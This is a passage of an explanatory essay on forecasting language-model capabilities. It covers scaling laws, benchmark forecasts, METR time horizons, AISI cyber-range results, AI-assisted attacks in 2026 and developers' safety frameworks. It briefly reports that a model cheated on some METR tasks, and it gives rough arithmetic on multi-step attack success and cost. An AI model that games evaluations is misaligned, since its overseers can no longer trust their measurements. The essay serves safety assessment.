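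General loss would have been a poor guide to this jump. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) notes that the largest Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, did only 7 points better than the version with 62 billion, so most of the 43-point rise didn't come from the last ninefold increase in size. Google had also trained the model on mathematical text, had it write out its working, and taken the most common answer from many attempts. Someone who had predicted PaLM's loss perfectly would still have needed to guess that Google would do all this. The contest didn't test scaling laws directly, since the forecasters could use any method, but it showed that a score can depend heavily on choices a loss curve leaves out.

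Steinhardt entered his own predictions in July 2022, and they were much better. According to his *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), the actual scores for June 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of his MATH forecast and the 66th of his MMLU forecast. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters, who also made new predictions that summer, got MATH roughly right but were again far too low on MMLU.

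He could also check the reasons he had published. For MATH, he had listed several possible improvements and found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was 19 points, from OpenAI researchers who had trained GPT-4 further on solutions written one step per line. By his earlier reasoning, a larger and better-trained model would account for about 6 of those points. He attributed much of the rest to the new layout, which OpenAI had introduced only to make the steps easier to separate. For MMLU, he had expected most of the gain to come from scaling up, and it did.

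Steinhardt pointed out that two good forecasts are a small sample, and he made them after the best MATH score had risen to 50%. His results suggest that people can forecast an ability reasonably well once models have clearly begun to acquire it. The rules also made forecasting easier by barring calculators. A few weeks after the 2023 deadline, a paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run code.

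In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong general forecasting records ("superforecasters") predicted scores for 2024. According to the institute's article *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts assigned probabilities of 21% and 25% to the MATH and MMLU results that occurred, and the superforecasters assigned 9% and 7%. In the first round, the superforecasters had put a 5% chance on a MATH score above 55% by 2024, a level that models passed by June 2023. Steinhardt thought the superforecasters had missed the news about Minerva.

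### GPT-4's coding score

In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave the first public account of a lab forecasting the abilities of one of its own models. The company had predicted GPT-4's loss, and had also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how well it would do on part of HumanEval.

For each programming problem, OpenAI estimated a model's pass rate, the share of the programs it wrote that worked. It then took the negative logarithm of each pass rate, averaged over a group of problems, and found that the result roughly followed a power law in training compute C:

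average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. Suppose the average is 2.30, meaning a typical (geometric mean) pass rate of 10%, and each tenfold increase in compute reduces it by a fifth. Three such increases raise the typical pass rate to 16%, then 23%, then 31%. As with the loss on a token, doubling a very low rate changes the average as much as doubling a high one, so early progress is visible long before a model becomes reliable.

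If a model never solves a problem, its measured pass rate is zero and the logarithm is undefined. If it solves the problem only once in 100,000 attempts, measuring the rate takes several hundred thousand samples. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them.

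OpenAI published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI recorded this forecast before GPT-4's training ended, using only information from before training began. But outsiders first saw it alongside the result, and nobody else can repeat the calculation because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training compute. The forecast covered how often GPT-4 would solve problems that much weaker models could already solve occasionally. It could not have included emergent abilities, which Wei and colleagues defined as those absent from smaller models.

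OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, citing tasks from the contest that McKenzie and colleagues described, on which larger models had done worse. It said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped other developers would make this a common goal. Predictions published before training would be much stronger evidence than those revealed afterwards, because outsiders would also see the failures.

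A later back-test suggests that forecasts become less reliable over larger gaps in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted a similar formula to the Pythia models and tried to predict the largest one's pass rate on one benchmark. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI had forecast across a thousandfold gap in compute, but it had designed its models to scale predictably and had selected the problems.

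### From compute to loss to accuracy

Many researchers now split a forecast into two steps, predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, had an early success with this method. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text, and used two formulas:

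L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

Err = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The first is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss, rewritten on the assumption that model size and data have equal exponents. C is compute, E is the loss that no model can remove, and M is the number of training tokens per parameter. Including M lets the formula cover models trained well past Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter.

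The second formula converts the loss L into Err, the share of wrong answers. ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and k and γ set how fast errors fall as the loss falls. With invented values of 0.85 for ε, 2.4 for k and 0.8 for γ, a model gets 70% of answers wrong at a loss of 3.5 nats, 63% at 3.0 and 53% at 2.5. The mirage paper's formula for exact match is the special case where ε and k are 1 and γ is the length of the answer in tokens.

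Gadre and colleagues fitted both formulas to small models, then used the first to predict a larger model's loss and put that loss into the second. They predicted the loss of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.7% from experiments that used about 300 times less compute. Using 20 times less compute, they also predicted its average error over 17 tests. The table shows how far off these forecasts were, as a percentage of the true error rate, and includes four individual tests. ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA contain science questions, and HellaSwag contains questions about how everyday scenes continue.

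| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

If a model gets 30% of HellaSwag questions wrong, a forecast that misses this error rate by 80% is off by 24 percentage points. The forecast errors on individual tests largely cancelled out in the average, as Finnveden had hoped in 2020.

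The second step needed experiments that used much more compute than the first. Leaving out the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the largest in the fit, raised the prediction error on the RedPajama average from 0.05% to 10.6%. A lab can therefore predict loss using models far smaller than the target, but it needs a model much closer in scale to predict even average accuracy.

The 17 tests were also a favourable selection. To measure real differences instead of noise, Gadre and colleagues kept only those of 46 available tests on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. They found that adding tests with scores near chance, such as MMLU, did not invalidate the result for the average. But small models had already begun to learn every task in the main average, so that average can't show whether the method would predict a new ability.

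### Tests that don't follow the formula

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined all 46 tests and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly as loss fell, as the formula describes. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

This is consistent with the earlier result, which was about an average over a chosen subset. The 61% figure doesn't measure the share of all abilities that are unpredictable, because no model in the data had more than 6.9 billion parameters, and a test that is too hard for all of them will show no trend even if larger models would improve steadily. The figure is still discouraging for forecasters, who have to work from small models and can't tell whether a flat trend will continue.

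The text used to measure loss also matters, because researchers need a common text to compare models trained on different collections. Lourie and colleagues did this for CoQA, a conversational question-answering test. When they measured loss on ordinary web pages, models trained on RedPajama seemed to reach good scores sooner than models trained on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. A lab could have picked either collection depending on this seemingly minor choice.

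They also compared the study with another that had used ten of the same tests, and the trends looked different on three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the study that gave models fewer answer options, but improved consistently in the other. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

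According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss is a much better guide to abilities when models share the same pretraining data. The paper cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that such models have similar abilities at the same loss, even if their size, design or tokenizer differs. A lab that keeps its data fixed can therefore rely on loss more than an outsider comparing different companies' models. But labs improve their data all the time, and each change may alter the relationship between loss and abilities. Even with fixed data, the lab needs to know how abilities change at losses it has not reached yet.

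### Giving small models part of the solution

If every small model scores zero on a test, fitting a formula to their scores can't predict how larger models will do. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) got information from such models by making the test easier in small steps.

They start with a worked solution to each problem and show the model part of it. The amount of help, H, runs from 0, which is the original test, to 1, which is the full solution with the final answer taken out. With enough help, even weak models get some problems right. The researchers test several small models at eleven levels of help and fit one formula to all the scores:

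accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1. L and A are the curve's lower and upper limits, and F is a floor, so the score can stay flat until the ability appears. β₁ and β₂ set how much compute and help each contribute, and β₃ shifts the curve sideways. To forecast a larger model's score on the real test, the researchers entered its compute and set H to zero.

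An invented example shows why this can work. The table uses the formula with F = 0, L = 0, A = 1, β₁ = 2, β₂ = 8 and β₃ = −48.

| Training FLOPs | No help | Half the help | All the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.005% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.03% | 2% | 50% |
| 10²¹ | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |
| 10²³ | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |

A forecaster with only the first three models would see almost nothing in the "no help" column. In the other two columns, going from half the help to all of it raises the score as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. If going from no help to half has the same effect, a model with 10²³ FLOPs and no help should match the 12% score of a model with 10²¹ FLOPs and half the help.

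The forecast therefore depends on help and compute substituting for each other at a steady rate. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that this roughly held for the models they tested, though more closely for some model families and methods than for others.

The small model was given three kinds of help. The first was the opening part of the solution, and the second was the whole solution with some of the words hidden. The third required a stronger "teacher" model with the same tokenizer. At every step, the program multiplied the teacher's score for each possible next token by H and added the result to the small model's own score. Because H is a multiplier in this method, it can go above 1.

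The clearest test used Delphi, a family of openly available models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOPs. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic word problems, the largest model got 25.9% right, while those below 10²² FLOPs scored 2% or less. Using a teacher and only models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the target's compute, the researchers predicted the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models without the teacher gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points.

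The researchers then tried the first two kinds of help on Delphi and four families of finished models from Alibaba and Google. They used GSM8K and two much harder tests, AIME (a mathematics competition) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level questions). Averaging the forecasts from the two kinds of help reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

Part of that improvement reflects how poorly ordinary curves forecast in this situation. An S-curve fitted to only two scores near zero can start rising at almost any point. For one model family, such a curve predicted nearly 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast with help was off by 3 points.

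Averaging also hides some of the method's difficulties. On Delphi, forecasts based on one of the two kinds of help were substantially too low and those based on the other were substantially too high, so part of the average's accuracy came from errors cancelling, which may not happen on a new test.

These were all back-tests, and the main comparison excluded every combination of model family and test on which even the largest model scored zero, because those scores would be trivial to predict. In a real forecast, nobody knows beforehand whether the next model will still fail. The headline error is therefore weak evidence of how often the method would predict an ability that then didn't appear.

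Training several copies of the small models, differing only in their random seeds, made the forecasts that used a teacher more accurate. Their average error was 3.3 points with three copies of most models and 10.2 points with one copy of each. This fits the earlier finding that luck can decide whether a small model learns a skill. There is only one copy of the largest Delphi model, so nobody knows how much its score owed to chance.

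The method needs solutions, which limits where labs can use it. Exam questions come with answers, but for an ability that no model has yet, people would have to write the solutions or find a stronger teacher. The teacher for Delphi was a small Llama model that had the full solution in its prompt, so it didn't need to solve the problems alone. But the forecasts were poor when the researchers used a model family's own models as teachers in the same way. They suggest extending the idea to longer tasks by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it, but they have not tested this.

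### Measuring how well a model follows an expert

Another way to get information from a weak model is to give it an expert's solution and record the probabilities it assigns to each next token. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right step. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, turned these probabilities into 80 measures. One counts how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely guesses.

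They tested the measures on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers had released copies saved throughout its training. They fitted curves to the copies from the first 80,000 updates and used them to predict accuracy after 1.4 million updates, about 18 times as many. Over ten multiple-choice tests, the typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for curves based on general loss and 5.5 for curves based on compute.

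The new measures gave the best predictions on only five of the ten tests. Their largest error was 7 points, on a test that a curve based on compute predicted almost exactly, but the other two methods each had a larger maximum error. Patel and colleagues followed one model through its training, so they haven't shown that the method can predict a large model's performance from a small one's. They also didn't try to extrapolate accuracy on hard reasoning problems, where a forecast would be most useful.

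### How post-training weakens the tie to compute

The formulas above that start from compute or general loss describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Labs then train the model further, in what is called post-training, to follow instructions, reason at length or do particular kinds of work. In 2023, OpenAI found that post-training with human feedback made little difference to GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams.

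OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025) describes two ways of making models more capable: scaling unsupervised learning, which is pretraining, and scaling chain-of-thought reasoning, in which models learn to think before they answer. A curve that relates pretraining compute to loss covers only the first.

Patel and colleagues found that general loss predicts little about the abilities of models with different kinds of post-training. They ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on web text and compared that ranking with the models' rankings on six hard tests. The average correlation was 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A combination of the measures based on expert solutions reached 0.81.

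Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what pretraining compute can still predict. They collected scores for about 7,000 versions of openly available models and estimated, for each level of pretraining compute, the score that only the best 2% of finished models exceeded. This score, which they called the capability boundary, followed an S-curve as compute increased. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, it was 83% on an instruction-following test and 54% on the hardest problems from MATH.

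To see whether the boundary lasted, the researchers fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If it still held, 2% of the new models should have beaten it. On four of the six tests, the actual share was within two percentage points of 2%. This is a fairly lenient standard, because the boundary could meet it even if twice as many models as expected beat the boundary. The later periods were also only three months long, and the researchers didn't extrapolate to more compute than the earlier models had used. They later checked about 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026, and most of the boundaries still held.

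The boundary for hard mathematics kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge. Later models of this size may have trained on much more text, so these changes don't measure the effect of post-training alone. But Zhang and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. After pretraining, the models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and following instructions.

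The same difference had appeared in Steinhardt's contests, where scaling up explained most of the progress on MMLU but much less of the progress on MATH. A lab can probably use its pretraining budget to forecast a model's knowledge more accurately than its ability to reason. Forecasting reasoning also requires predicting what the lab will do after pretraining, and what other people will do with the model if its parameters are public.

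Forecasters can allow for this by using a model's release date instead of its compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) back-tested six methods and chose one that extends the trend in models' Elo ratings over time, then uses an S-curve to convert the rating into a benchmark score. Elo ratings measure relative strength and were originally used for chess players. The paper rejected forecasts based on compute within a single model family, which would be too low because they leave out the improvements that come with each new family. It published its forecasts in advance, in February 2025, with separate versions for limited and thorough elicitation.

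A trend over time includes the effects of better data, post-training and tools, even if forecasters don't identify them, but a lab can't use it to predict what a particular training run will produce. Forecasts based on the trend are also too low when progress speeds up. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster checks ten predictions made that January. By early March, one about the length of software tasks that AI could complete already looked too low.

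## From test scores to dangerous capabilities

Several of the jumps on the 2022 charts became more gradual once researchers gave credit for partly correct answers. Partial credit doesn't work for a cyberattack, because an intruder who completes nineteen of the twenty steps between an employee's laptop and the company's secrets still doesn't get the secrets. A safety team therefore has to care about the all-or-nothing score.

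### A twenty-step attack

Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and a model completes each step with the same probability, whatever happened before. The chance that one attempt succeeds is that probability raised to the power 20. The table also shows the chance of at least one success in 10 or 100 independent attempts.

| Chance of completing each step | One attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
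|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 11% | 69% |
| 90% | 12% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 36% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On a task with 20 independent steps that must all succeed, a model that improves from 80% to 95% reliability per step becomes about 31 times more likely to succeed in one attempt. This would look like a jump on a chart of single-attempt success rates.

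An attack becomes dangerous at a lower per-step success rate when the attacker can repeat it. At 80% per step, a tester who runs the attack once will almost certainly see it fail, while an attacker with 100 tries has a 69% chance of getting in. A careful tester can also run the attack hundreds of times and catch the rare successes before the model becomes reliable. But repeated attempts only make the steep rise come earlier and don't remove it. In the last column, the chance of success rises from 8% at 70% per step to 69% at 80% per step.

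Real attempts at the same task are not independent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, runs each of its tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help little on tasks a model always fails, and in a real attack each failure may alert the defender. A criminal who doesn't need a particular victim can avoid both problems by trying 100 companies once each.

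An agent that can notice a failed step and retry it improves its chance of success much more. Allowing one retry per step raises the success rate for each step from 80% to 96%, and the chance of completing all 20 steps from 1.2% to 44%. This improvement comes entirely from better software around an unchanged model.

### Dangerous abilities without a new pretraining run

A model could become dangerous without a larger pretraining run. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practises tasks and the training program rewards its successes.

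Test results also depend on how many tokens a model can use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its main set of security tests. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do. Without it, recent models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate where their ability runs out. In longer tests, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected performance to keep improving beyond that. Recent models gained the most from a larger budget, so a fixed limit understates their ability more than that of older models.

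A developer can also keep improving a model after outsiders have tested it. After AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer version of the model, which completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

The number of users also matters. If one person in 100,000 looks for ways to misuse a model, a product with 10 million users has 100 such people, all trying different prompts and tools for as long as the model is available, while the developer's testers may have had only a few weeks. A forecast of pretraining loss doesn't account for how many people will try to misuse the model, which prompts and tools they will use, or how long they will have.

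### How long a task can models finish?

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put long, many-step tasks on one scale. METR pays human experts to do tasks in software, machine learning and security, and records how long they take. It fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results to estimate how the model's chance of success varies with the time a task takes an expert. The 50% horizon is the expert time at which that chance is one half. It measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes an expert two hours.

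Time horizons grew steadily in the early record. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's 2025 paper, gives a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is a 1,500-fold increase over about six years, or one doubling every seven months.

Then progress sped up. AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 update, with the best models finishing tasks that take a person about a working week. Over two years, the horizon grows about elevenfold at the old rate and about fiftyfold if it doubles every 4.2 months.

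Each company's progress may have sped up only once. In a 2026 post, nostalgebraist found that, on Epoch AI's index of general capability, the slope for OpenAI's models had roughly doubled in 2024 and the slope for Anthropic's had roughly doubled in late 2025. Both lines were fairly straight before and after the change. He suspected that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning had sped up both companies, and that Anthropic had reached that stage later. A 2025 post, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*, had argued that a doubling time of about four months already included the easy gains from this method, and predicted that the fast trend would continue without accelerating further. A doubling time of 3.6 months is close to that four-month figure.

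METR's time horizon chart is better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what a particular model can do. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

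The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. A model family that improved at a constant rate would appear to improve quickly over the first range and then slow down.

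METR warns that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it was using in May 2026, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

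People whose job is to follow these numbers have also underestimated AI progress. A METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the task set had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. Given the twenty-step attack, the 14 are more worrying than the four.

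### Clean tasks and real work

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answer. Ordinary work is messier, and models do much worse at it. METR added more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One was to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

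Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference using data on the tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI agents, including figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). He extended METR's results with a general capability index and estimated that the best model in September 2026 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of 12 minutes for real tasks, and 177 times Google's. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, these problems are unlikely to explain all of a difference this large.

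This is a strong reason to doubt that AI will soon take over AI research, but it is much less reassuring about hacking. An intruder usually knows at once whether they have obtained the administrator's password, so much of hacking consists of checkable tasks. Models have improved fastest on tasks of this kind, which are also the easiest for developers to train them on by reinforcement learning.

### Cyber and biology evaluations

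*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government summary of AISI's security tests, reports that success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. In 2025, a model also completed for the first time an expert-level task that would require up to ten years of experience.

AISI also estimates a cyber time horizon, using an 80% success rate and the limit of 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to every 4.7 months. At the first rate the horizon grows almost threefold in a year, and at the second almost sixfold. The trend looked robust, since leaving out any one model moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

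Within weeks, two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, scored well above both of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) trend lines. AISI later described their results in April 2026 as among the largest jumps it had seen. It couldn't determine how large the jumps were because the test set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI was also unsure whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

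The institute's simulated attacks, which it calls cyber ranges, are closer to the twenty-step example. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and takes place on a small, undefended company network. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If every step were equally hard and independent, those results would correspond to success rates of 98.4% and 96.3% per step, so a small difference per step would double the success rate for the whole attack. With ten attempts each, the difference between the models could also be luck.

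AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 out of 12 times.

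A general measure of ability would have given little hint of this. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch AI's index of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. That four-point difference accompanied a change from complete failure to complete success on this test. It is the clearest recent case of an abrupt specific result alongside smooth general progress. However, nobody has published runs from a model in between, and the success rate would not show partial progress by GPT-5.6 Sol.

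The attacks were cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000.

Zorz also lists AISI's caveats. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. No security staff were watching the network, one important Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But the simulation also lacked the forgotten accounts and neglected servers that can make real companies easier to attack. The result is good evidence that the models' ability jumped, but weak evidence of how often such an attack would work on a real company.

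System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, also describe improvements over the previous model. In an assessment for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this judgement mainly on one task, in which a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic, which also had the chance to edit the text. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. An improvement over the last model is weaker evidence of a jump than a score above the trend, so system cards would be more useful if they gave the score that the trend had predicted.

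There is less public evidence on biology than on cyber. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers several fields. According to DIGIT, it found that models now outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not otherwise have done. Neither finding gives a trend line like the one for cyber.

Repeated attempts are also less practical in biology. A failed exploit takes a few minutes and costs a few dollars, while a failed experiment can take weeks and use up materials, and a person has to carry it out. Because a would-be attacker can't easily run 100 experiments, per-step reliability and the person's own skill matter more. This may delay the danger, but it also means fewer small failures that could serve as a warning.

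### Ability and impact

A capable model does no damage until somebody uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the invention of AI methods, the development of applications and the adoption of those applications happen on different timescales. Electricity and the internet changed the world only as people built products around them and organisations rearranged their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects on the economy and society to take decades for the same reason, however well models score on benchmarks.

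The distinction is sound and explains why a sudden rise in test scores need not produce a sudden change in the world. But the frictions that slow adoption mostly affect lawful organisations. A hospital has to worry about liability, staff training and even a 1% failure rate, whereas a criminal can accept a 99% failure rate. Once one person has packaged a criminal method as software, others can copy it quickly.

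In September 2026, David Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could, and that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow as a result (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

For some months, though, events seemed to support Narayanan and Kapoor. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in June that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but Martin wrote on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

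### The attacks of autumn 2026

Two months later, the NCSC blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (summarised in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model find and exploit weaknesses with little supervision. Security professionals had built such tools to test their clients' defences. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

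According to the NCSC, the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than human ones, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave typical attackers no capability they could not already have obtained. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect.

On that description, the September jump was in adoption. A packaged tool and a low price had made an existing kind of attack worth running at scale, and no new model could suddenly do something that no attacker could do before.

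Attackers' use of AI still depended on how capable the models were. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 and the strongest open model in its tests, was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on short security tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it was about level with Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in earlier tests. By the summer, anyone could download a model with roughly the hacking skill that only the leading companies had offered the winter before. If that skill had just passed the point at which automated attacks pay for themselves, attackers would have adopted them quickly even though the skill was growing smoothly.

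This explanation fits the dates, but the NCSC hasn't published the data needed to test it. Some of the rise may also reflect better detection, since investigators recognise a noisy, well-known tool more easily than an unfamiliar one. September's rise is much weaker evidence of a sudden change in ability than the Zero Energy results, but it is good evidence that use can change suddenly even when ability doesn't.

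In an earlier assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC had judged it highly likely that AI tools would give more states and criminals the means to break into computers, but it could not predict the month. By 1 December the agency had also changed how it described AI's abilities, in a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### How safety frameworks allow for jumps

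In a safety framework, a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for, when it will test, and what it will do if a model has one. Any schedule of tests relies on the continuity premise, because it works only if a model that is safe at one test doesn't become dangerous before the next.

Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic would test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra compute. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design warning tests that a model would fail while it still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

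A model that only just avoids a warning at one test can have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, and would then need a further 1.5-fold increase to become dangerous. This margin exists only if warning signs appear at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. If an ability went from no sign to full strength within a threefold increase, a model could pass one test without any warning and be dangerous by the next.

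In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic kept the factor of four but allowed up to six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation to build up before a full assessment. Version 3.0, from February 2026, relies more on published risk reports, due every three to six months.

AISI's cyber trend gives a rough idea of how much capability can grow over such intervals. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon grows by 56% in three months and by about 140% in six. A framework could easily include a margin of that size. But the seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview would have exceeded a six-month margin as soon as the model arrived.

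The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had a tighter rule, which called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The April 2025 version ties testing mainly to events, such as a new frontier model or a significant change in how people can use an existing one, and sets no compute multiple for the margin. That suits a period in which post-training can add as much capability as it did between GPT-4o and o3. Whoever sets each threshold then has to judge how large the margin should be.

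### Limits based on loss

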